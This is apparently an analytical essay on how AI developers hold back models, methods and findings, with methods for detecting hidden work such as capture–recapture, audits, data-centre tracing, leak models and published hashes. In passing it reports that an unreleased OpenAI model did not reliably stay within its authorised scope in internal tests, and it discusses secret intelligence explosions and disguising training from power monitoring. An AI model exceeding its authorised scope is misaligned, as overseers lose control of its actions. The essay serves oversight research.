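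This is much stronger evidence than a test with ordinary prompts, but it applies only to the tasks the testers chose and the effort they made. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on contest puzzles. Eight months after the model's release, Fort's scanner used it to detect the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs and the 26-year-old memory error in four out of four. OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, because spotting a flaw is far from carrying out an attack. But its tests did not measure how well the model could search old code for flaws when someone ran it cheaply on every file.

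Testers can allow for methods discovered later by adding a safety margin. If a new method might improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute, as in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, testers could ask whether a model trained with that much more compute would still be safe to release. This is only a rough guide, because a method may help far more on one dangerous task than on an average benchmark. Open-weight developers need a larger margin, since people can keep trying new methods on the same weights for as long as copies exist.

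## How much do AI developers hold back, and for how long?

Even a model's developers do not know about its dormant capabilities. Developers also knowingly hold back training methods, whole models and the findings that models produce. How long they do this is hard to establish, because most of the dates come from the developers themselves, after they have decided to disclose what they held back.

Methods tend to stay secret longest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld both, citing competition and safety. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. A developer may never publish a method, so outsiders often learn of it only when a rival publishes something similar. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave them a method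 for training reasoning models, although they still can't tell how closely it matches the one behind OpenAI's o1. Developers release models and findings more often than methods, sometimes with dates.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, after Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. On 7 April, six weeks after staff gained access, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not be made generally available.

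Instead, it gave a group of organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing, on the condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Google, which develops competing models, but not OpenAI. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Ordinary customers, most security researchers and most of the world's software makers did not get access.

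Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers because the skills that help a defender find flaws would also help an attacker. Anthropic states in a footnote that its own safety policy did not require the restriction. Willison (2026), an outside developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

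Anthropic withheld findings as well as the model. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, but it described only some of those that already had fixes. For many others it published a hash, which will let it prove later what it knew in April without helping anyone find the flaw now. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Until someone fixes them, these flaws are the same kind of secret as BUSBY's exploits, and others may find them too.

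Anthropic then widened access in stages. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 already taking part. It also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, though OpenAI had come close within weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* as the first Mythos-tier model open to everyone.

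Fable 5 withheld from the public the capability that had worried Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 sent certain questions, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Selected partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models, so access was not continuous after June.

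On 6 October, 32 weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened an expanded access programme for security professionals. They can apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work. Ordinary customers still could not get help with an attack without defeating the safeguards.

### OpenAI's shelved model and its 722 manuscripts

OpenAI held back a model for a different reason, which was partly concern about what the model would do by itself. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do, which is a problem when it is used inside the company as well as outside it.

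A week later, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026), which presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind a claim the company had made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a check could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

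Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld many of its findings, whereas OpenAI published findings but did not release the model that produced them. A rival who reads OpenAI's manuscripts learns that a machine can produce such proofs, but not how OpenAI trained the system. The rival also can't work out how often the model fails from its 722 successes without knowing how many problems it tried.

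### How long the gaps have lasted

The table lists cases with usable dates, including some older ones already covered in the history of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives the date for the first Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4 documents show when that model's training ended.

| Model | When the developer had it | What happened next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | By February 2019 | Public release, November 2019 | About 9 months or more |
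| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2020 | Published paper, December 2021 | 12 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 10 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Announcement and partner access, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos class, cybersecurity blocked | 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
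| Mythos class, for approved security professionals | 24 February 2026 | Expanded access programme, 6 October 2026 | 32 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | Still described as unreleased on 24 November 2026 | More than 7 weeks |

Some of the starting points are the end of training, while the one for Mythos Preview is the first wide use of an early version, which was probably weaker than the final model. Fable 5 was a later model than Mythos Preview, so its row shows how long the public waited for a model of the same class.

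The public may start using a model before its official release date. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft revealed that its search engine Bing had been running on an early version for five weeks, so members of the public had been using the model without knowing what it was.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a new capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. GPT-4 fits that range, Gopher and the first Claude took longer, and Mythos Preview took six weeks. The table has too few entries to improve much on his guess.

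The table probably understates the gaps. It leaves out models that developers never released or never dated, and the longest gaps are the most likely to still be ongoing. The declassified cases had the same bias.

Even when developers hold models back only briefly, at least one of them usually has an unreleased model that is better than its public one. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 18 weeks and keeps each one for 6 weeks before release. It then has a better unreleased model a third of the time. With five such developers on unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one has such a model on a given day is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%. If a single developer keeps each model for 15 weeks instead of 6, the share of time it has one rises from 33% to 83%. A better model need not have a new dangerous capability, so these percentages are upper limits on how often developers are holding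 back a better model that does.

### How large the hidden lead was in late 2026

The length of a delay is a poor measure of how much better the withheld model is. By Anthropic's own account, its best public model in spring 2026 was well behind its best internal one. When it released Opus 4.8, the company wrote that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, which it was still withholding. In August it described an internal system called Model 2 in a published risk report. Outsiders knew about Model 2 only because Anthropic had told them, though Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) calls it secret.

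By November the lead may have been larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

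The sources were unnamed, "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and alarmed employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But some public evidence supports their claims. Besides OpenAI's manuscripts, Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that is more than 150 years old.

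A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Rojas (2026) quotes the announcement in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents it as a delay to a model, which is easy to confuse with withholding one. Anthropic had no new model to withhold during those weeks because pre-training had not begun.

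Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait restricts how the company uses a model internally before release, so the public would see no difference if the release schedule stayed the same.

### Why developers keep things back

Developers usually cite the risk of misuse when they withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Security is a related motive, and Amodei wanted the extra weeks partly to better protect the model's weights. A public release also lets competitors collect outputs for distillation, so a developer that fears copying has reason to delay even a harmless model.

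Commercial advantage is a harder motive to observe, because few companies cite it and it often leads to the same decision as caution. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Two months later, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A small release at a high price would suit a company short of computing power as well as one worried about hackers. Anthropic's account is still believable given what outside testers found, but an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

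Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, giving the unusual reason that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a similar system, that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed.

A company might also hide a capability from its own government for fear that officials would slow the company down or take it over. Most arguments about future secrecy include this motive, but there is little evidence that any company has acted on it so far. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities with US officials when it announced the model.

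### Will they become more secretive?

Kokotajlo expects secrecy to grow as companies approach AGI, which he defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that companies will tighten security and divide staff into groups that know little about each other's work. Their leaders will fear alarming the public and prompting competitors to try harder to catch up. He also expects companies to need fewer people, because AI systems will do much of the research.

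How long a secret can last depends most on how many people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 30 people, it is about 74%.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass humans in every field. The essay points out that a company can monitor everything its AI workers write, erase their memories and stop them from leaving, so a few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. AI systems could also watch the remaining human staff for signs of leaking. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, argue more broadly in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the public has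 been able to follow AI progress for the past decade, but that automated research inside a company could be much faster and out of sight.

Governments were poorly placed to notice when developers held models back. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote that the US and British AI institutes at that time assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking models in use inside companies.

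Money is the most obvious pressure against holding back. Investors want users and revenue, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* estimates that an intelligence explosion would likely cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a much wider range of possible costs. The essay suggests that a company could keep selling weaker models while reserving its best for itself. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it sold Opus 4.8 while holding back a stronger model, although it had announced the stronger one. A reader of the essay raised the harder problem that competitors sell slightly worse models cheaply. A company that holds back its best system for long may therefore lose customers.

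Recruitment also favours openness, because researchers want to work somewhere well known and many want to publish under their own names. Staff who leave take what they know with them. Automation may weaken both pressures if a company comes to need fewer researchers, but in November 2026 more than two dozen sources still spoke to a single reporter.

The essay judged a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and assumed that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. If the sources who spoke to Mills are right, that had changed within about a year and a half. But the change was public knowledge, so companies were restricting access to their best models more than hiding that they existed. When the public knows about a model but can't use it, customers and outside testers are worse off, while rivals still learn that such a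 model is possible.

Secrecy may also fail against the parties it is meant to keep out. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress while Soviet spies reported on it. He once thought openness would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. The history of o1 is some evidence against his current view, since DeepSeek seems to have committed to large-scale reinforcement learning only after OpenAI showed that it worked.

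### How quickly industrial secrets reached rivals

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries how soon rivals learned about their work. Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The information spread through staff who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, shared suppliers and customers, patents, and the examination of finished products.

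Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products, which makes sense because a rival can buy a product and take it apart. A training method is a process, and people who use the model see only its answers. Distillation still lets a rival copy some of the results without learning the method.

These routes exist in AI too, and some are probably faster. Many of the leading companies are near each other in San Francisco, they hire from one another, and several rent computing from the same suppliers. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs there tend to "diffuse around informally". Anthropic was rumoured to have reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a year is far too long an estimate for some ideas.

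Mansfield's times also have different implications for AI, because development is faster. A major new product in his industries often took three years or more, so the news was likely to reach rivals before the project was half finished. An AI company can train and release a model within a year. If decisions still took 12 to 18 months to leak, most models would be public before competitors heard that anyone was building them. His survey is therefore good evidence that companies struggle to keep technical secrets for several years, but it doesn't show whether an AI laboratory can keep one for six months, which is the period that matters here. The firms were also estimating what their rivals knew, and a firm may not notice a leak.

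### Safety research that companies do not publish

Companies also hold back research on making AI systems safe, where secrecy does more obvious harm. Hiding a dangerous capability at least slows down a competitor that has to rediscover it, but when companies hide a safety technique from each other, each has to invent it separately, as in Wiener's wartime example, and one of them may release a model that the other could have made safer.

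Evidence of unpublished research comes mainly from current and former staff. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. He was referring largely to work on practical problems such as abuse and hate speech. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its work relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) was published. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. These accounts can all be true because they concern different kinds of work and different people.

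According to a Financial Times report described in the essay, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo covers more than safety research, and former staff told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company published safety research, though not all of it, even when this hurt it commercially. The author's impression was that Anthropic weighed the benefits of each paper against dual-use risks and commercial costs, and leaned towards publishing. Another senior researcher there later said that staff were generally free to publish, but that teams also consider whether a paper is worth the effort.

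Lack of time probably explains much of the unpublished work, as the essay acknowledges. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a working way around a released model's safeguards. More troublingly, a company might keep a useful technique to itself because customers pay for safer models, or hide one that it considers too expensive to use. The essay's best evidence for this comes from the self-driving car industry, where people interviewed for a 2025 study said that their companies treated crash data as a competitive advantage.

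Nobody has counted how often two AI companies solve the same safety problem separately. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may catch the first one's mistakes and will understand the technique better for having built it. The effect on outside researchers is easier to overlook. They have to guess what the companies are already doing, so they may repeat that work, or avoid an obvious project because they wrongly assume a company has started it.

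In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The public description does not appear to cover methods for dealing with those capabilities. If the companies follow the agreement, they may learn of one another's dangerous capabilities before the public does, so a rival that matches one soon after its announcement may have known about it beforehand.

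## How can hidden prior work be detected, or its amount bounded?

Outsiders rarely see inside an AI company or a classified programme, so they have to infer hidden work from indirect signs. Two investigators may find some of the same secrets, researchers in a busy field may stop publishing, or a satellite may photograph a small building with far more cooling equipment than its size would explain. Such signs can give an estimate or an upper limit, but the assumptions behind them are often doubtful, especially when someone is trying to conceal the work.

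### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many things two searchers have both missed.

Suppose one researcher finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second researcher found 12 of the first one's 40 flaws, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all the flaws, the program has 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they found 58 different flaws, so 42 would remain undiscovered. With only 12 flaws in common, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 65 to 130.

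The formula assumes that the second researcher is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first one found it. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, but both researchers use a tool that can detect only 50 of them. They would have about 24 in common, and the formula would give a total of 50. They would think they had missed 4 flaws when they had missed 54. If they instead read mostly different parts of the program and had only 4 flaws in common, the formula would give 300, which is far too high.

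The estimate tends to be too low when AI models do the searching, because they find many of the same things. David and Gervais tested models on six known flaws, which allows a very small check of the formula. GPT-5.5 found three, and the Claude model found one of those three. The formula gives 3 × 1 / 1 = 3, half the true number. One shared flaw is too few to prove anything, but it was among the most straightforward of the six, the kind we would expect both models to find.

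Investigators could use the same method to look for secret data centres, by comparing a list from satellite images with one from chip sales. But an operator who disguises a building probably also buys chips through intermediaries. Both lists would then miss the same sites, so investigators should treat the estimate as a minimum.

Sometimes there is only one list, and researchers have to judge how much it leaves out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips smugglers took to China despite American export controls. It counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. The median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The direct evidence could cover nearly all of the smuggling or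 less than a fifth of it. Even a perfect count would not show how many secret projects exist, since smuggled chips may be running ordinary chatbots.

### What silence can reveal

Georgy Flyorov inferred from missing physics papers that the Americans were working on a bomb. The strength of this kind of inference depends on how often researchers in a field stop publishing for other reasons.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a government has a secret project in some field. If it has one, the field goes quiet with probability 60%, because the best researchers stop publishing. If it has none, the field goes quiet with probability 5%. After the field goes quiet, the chance of a secret project is

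0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%

If the field keeps publishing, the chance that a secret project exists falls only to about 4%, because many such projects would leave enough researchers outside to keep publishing.

Silence is much weaker evidence of a secret project when everyone publishes little. If a field would go quiet half the time without a secret project, the same calculation puts the probability of one at 12% instead of 57%. Even if a secret project always made the field go quiet, the probability would rise only to 18%. Many AI developers now withhold so much about their models that readers can infer very little from the absence of a paper on a training method.

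A change in one group's habits may be more informative. If a team that used to publish on AI and hacking stops while its colleagues continue, the company's general policy can't explain the change. But the team may have left to start a business, and a careful organisation could hide the change by having its researchers keep publishing harmless work. The American government's annual count of patent secrecy orders is more direct evidence than silence, because it gives a total, though not what the orders cover.

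### Audits that find nothing

Suppose auditors examine n of a company's training runs, chosen at random, and find nothing dangerous. If a fraction p of all the runs were dangerous, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, 300 clean checks would let the auditors say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the runs are dangerous.

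This assumes that a check always detects a dangerous run. If it detects only a fraction s of them, the limit is about 3/(n × s). For 300 clean checks, the limit rises to 2% if s is 0.5 and to 10% if s is 0.1. Auditors can estimate s by planting known cases and counting how many the checks detect, as researchers did when they locked abilities behind passwords. Auditors may overestimate s if real dangerous runs are harder to detect than planted ones.

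A low rate is not very reassuring when a single case could do great harm. If the company has made 5,000 training runs, a rate of 1% means 50 runs. If exactly one run is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including it, and the auditors would need to check 4,750 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The company could also leave the dangerous run off the list it gives the auditors, and then they could check every run on the list without finding it.

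On the other hand, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a party that wants to stay covert loses if it fails to hide even once. It cites work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Five independent methods that each have a 30% chance of exposing a project would together have an 83% chance, but if one precaution defeats three of them, the chance falls to 51%.

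### Chips, buildings and electricity

Secretly training a large model takes thousands of chips, space to house them and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily outsiders could find data centres of different sizes. The table shows why small ones are hard to find.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
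| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One analysis concludes that investigators could find most data centres above about 10 MW if the owners weren't trying to hide them. The threshold comes from a study in which a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are also hard to identify from electricity records. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use a lot of power day and night.

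Sales records account for more AI chips than lists of identified sites do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its list of identified sites accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

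One assessment is that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger size would be difficult. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 calculations in three months, roughly the amount outside estimates give for training GPT-4. Large hidden projects are therefore possible in principle, but they would have far less computing power than the leading companies.

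Some proposed hiding places look impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites would have a good chance of spotting a large underwater site before it was running if they watched the yards that build such structures and the ships that lay cables, though the site might escape notice after that. A state could more easily hide a data center's electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply about that much without a grid connection.

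Inspectors with legal access would be much better at detecting hidden work than outsiders. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for an imagined agreement between the United States and China that lets each inspect the other's data centres. The project thinks the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a covert project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion.

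These figures are guesses about an agreement that does not exist. The 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips of today's stock, enough for several large clusters. The decade is the estimated time for a covert project to overtake everyone. It could match a capability that others had already announced much sooner, especially if it could study an open-weight model.

Inspectors may be able to detect AI training by metering a data centre's power use. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication between chips, roughly once a second, which makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that inspectors could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from this rhythm, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but monitoring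 for a whole day still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. The method only works at sites inspectors already know about, and it doesn't show whether the model being trained is dangerous.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes published the best-known model of how long secrets last, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a year, the model sets the yearly rate of exposure at 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the internet surveillance revealed by Edward Snowden, the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic evidence from the FBI. His estimate of p most favourable to secrecy was about 4 in a million. At that rate, up to 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with less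 than a 5% chance of exposure.

This estimate of p is based only on exposed secrets, which makes leaks look too common. It also counts everyone at an organisation as knowing the secret, which makes leaks look too rare, since most of the National Security Agency's staff probably knew nothing about the programme Snowden exposed. The Tuskegee study is an odd example of a secret, because doctors had published reports on it in medical journals for decades. The model also assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, although one person's decision may encourage others.

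If 1,000 people at an AI company know about a project, Grimes's low figure for the chance of any one person leaking it implies a 0.4% chance of exposure within a year. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking it, exposure would be nearly certain. Grimes's figure is probably much too low for AI companies, because more than two dozen people told one reporter about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if 10,000 people knew as much as these sources did, that would be a rate of about 0.24% a year, some 600 times his figure. However, people may be more willing to discuss a dispute over known models than to reveal a project nobody has heard of.

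Grimes also dealt with exposure to the public, but a rival may learn of a project much sooner, as happened with the Manhattan Project. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers during the Second World War, and most of the public did not learn of it until 1974. But John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

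Leaks can expose hidden work only if people believe them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that people might dismiss an employee's warning as hype because they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs, internal papers or the model's own research. Another suggested that a company could stage false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one.

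Hiring records may give less warning as AI systems do more of the research. According to the essay, a company could move the people it no longer needed to other teams to avoid a conspicuous wave of departures. Outsiders might still notice that it has far more computing power than its public products need. But they would have to know how much computing power each product uses, and the company could mislead them by serving customers with a model that needs less than they assume.

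### Proving later that something existed

The hashes that Anthropic published for unfixed flaws are short strings that a standard procedure calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. For a well-designed procedure, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file existed when the hash came out.

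In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working exploits. These documents cover flaws in web browsers, cryptography libraries, the Linux kernel and other software. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For any flaw it reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

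Until the documents are published, the hashes are almost useless as evidence. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". David and Gervais left the hashed exploits out of their experiment because outsiders couldn't inspect them. Even after publication, a hash shows only that someone had the finding by a certain date, not whether they found it themselves or stole it.

Fifteen hashes also can't confirm that Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws, since it chose which ones to include. A developer could provide stronger evidence by publishing a hash of every report and letting an outsider choose some at random to read in confidence. The outsider could then estimate how many of the reports were real. Hashing every report would also let readers detect selective disclosure by comparing the number of hashes with the number of reports later published. Without that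 comparison, someone who hashed 100 guesses and published only the five correct ones could seem much more accurate than they were.

Two developers can't tell whether they have found the same flaw by comparing hashes, because they will have described it differently. A trusted third party could read both sets of reports and count the overlap, which would allow a capture–recapture estimate without telling either developer what the other had found. An outsider could uncover a short or predictable statement by hashing likely guesses until one matched, but adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

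### What developers have to disclose

Laws can require some disclosure of models that a company uses only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The act also protects whistleblowers, but mainly staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks.

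The California summaries are probably the most useful legal source on internal models, but they are confidential, so they help the state more than the public or rival developers. The company also makes the assessments itself, so if it never tests an internal model for a dangerous capability, it has nothing to report about that capability. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

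The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 calculations in training, or after they learn that it will. But according to the act's preamble, the duties on such models should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. Even a company's most capable model may therefore fall outside the rules if the company uses it only for its own research.

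Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could learn much more than a regulator who reads summaries. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. The evaluators will find more if they can see every model and choose which ones to test, and they will be able to tell the public more if they can publish without the company's approval. They can't report on governments or on developers that have not invited them in.

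### Which method suits which secret?

Some methods are suited to particular kinds of hidden work:

| Hidden work | Most useful methods | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported software flaws | Comparing two separate searches | Flaws that neither searcher can find |
| A large unknown data centre | Satellite images, sales and electricity records | Small or well-disguised sites |
| An unreleased model at a known company | Embedded evaluators, required disclosures, whistleblowers | Models that the company keeps off its list |
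| A classified government programme | Missing papers, changes in hiring, leaks | Programmes in fields that already publish little |
| A dormant capability in a released model | Tests of the model itself | Abilities that the testers cannot draw out |

None of these works well for detecting a cheap new training or prompting method. Two people can develop one on rented computers, without a new building, unusual electricity use or a noticeable gap in journal publications. Unless one of them talks, outsiders may learn of it only when someone else finds the same method and publishes it.

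## What do secrecy and rediscovery rates imply for forecasts?

When outsiders learn of a capability only after its developer announces it or someone else rediscovers it, the public record dates it too late. Most forecasts start from that record. The size of the error depends on which of four dates the forecaster means by the date when AI "can do" something.

### Four dates for one capability

A capability first exists when some system could show it with little elicitation effort, even if nobody has tried. It is first noticed when someone sees the system do it. It becomes public when outsiders can find evidence of it, and widely available when people without special access can use it.

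Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, for example, existed by February 2026. Someone at Anthropic noticed it before it became public in April, and it still wasn't widely available in October.

People can also think of a way to draw out a capability before any model has it. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI's staff had discussed step-by-step prompting before they trained GPT-3, and so before AI Dungeon's players found it. He thinks the technique didn't spread at first because it didn't yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3.

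The date a capability becomes public is only an upper bound on when it first existed. A lower bound has to come from other evidence, such as when the necessary chips or methods became available.

Regular testing narrows the range but leaves some delay. If a developer tests its models every three months, a capability that arises at a random time goes undetected for six weeks on average, even if the test never misses it. Developers often hope for earlier warning from precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two may appear together, for instance when a better elicitation method improves both. A forecast that relies on a long interval between them would then fail without warning.

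### How secrecy distorts trends

If every capability became public exactly six months after it first existed, a chart of public dates would have the right slope but run six months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that Epoch AI's general capability index is currently rising by about 15 points a year, so a six-month delay would put the best hidden system 7 or 8 points ahead of the best public one.

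The slope of the public trend is wrong if the gap between private and public capabilities changes. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed a range of three to nine months for this gap. If it grew from three months to nine over two years, outsiders would see only 18 months of progress, and a true rise of 15 points a year would look like 11. If it shrank from nine months to three over the same period, that rise would look like 19 points a year. Someone reading the chart could easily mistake growing secrecy for a technical slowdown, or a run of quick releases for a breakthrough.

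### How forecasters treat systems they cannot see

Many forecasting questions are designed to resolve on public evidence. On the website Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A companion question about a stronger "general AI system" uses the same words. If a company built either system in secret, the corresponding question would not resolve.

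The stronger system also has to meet specific criteria. Those listed in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, include reliably passing a two-hour test in which judges try to tell the system from a human. The judges need access to the system, so the question could resolve some time after the public first hears of it.

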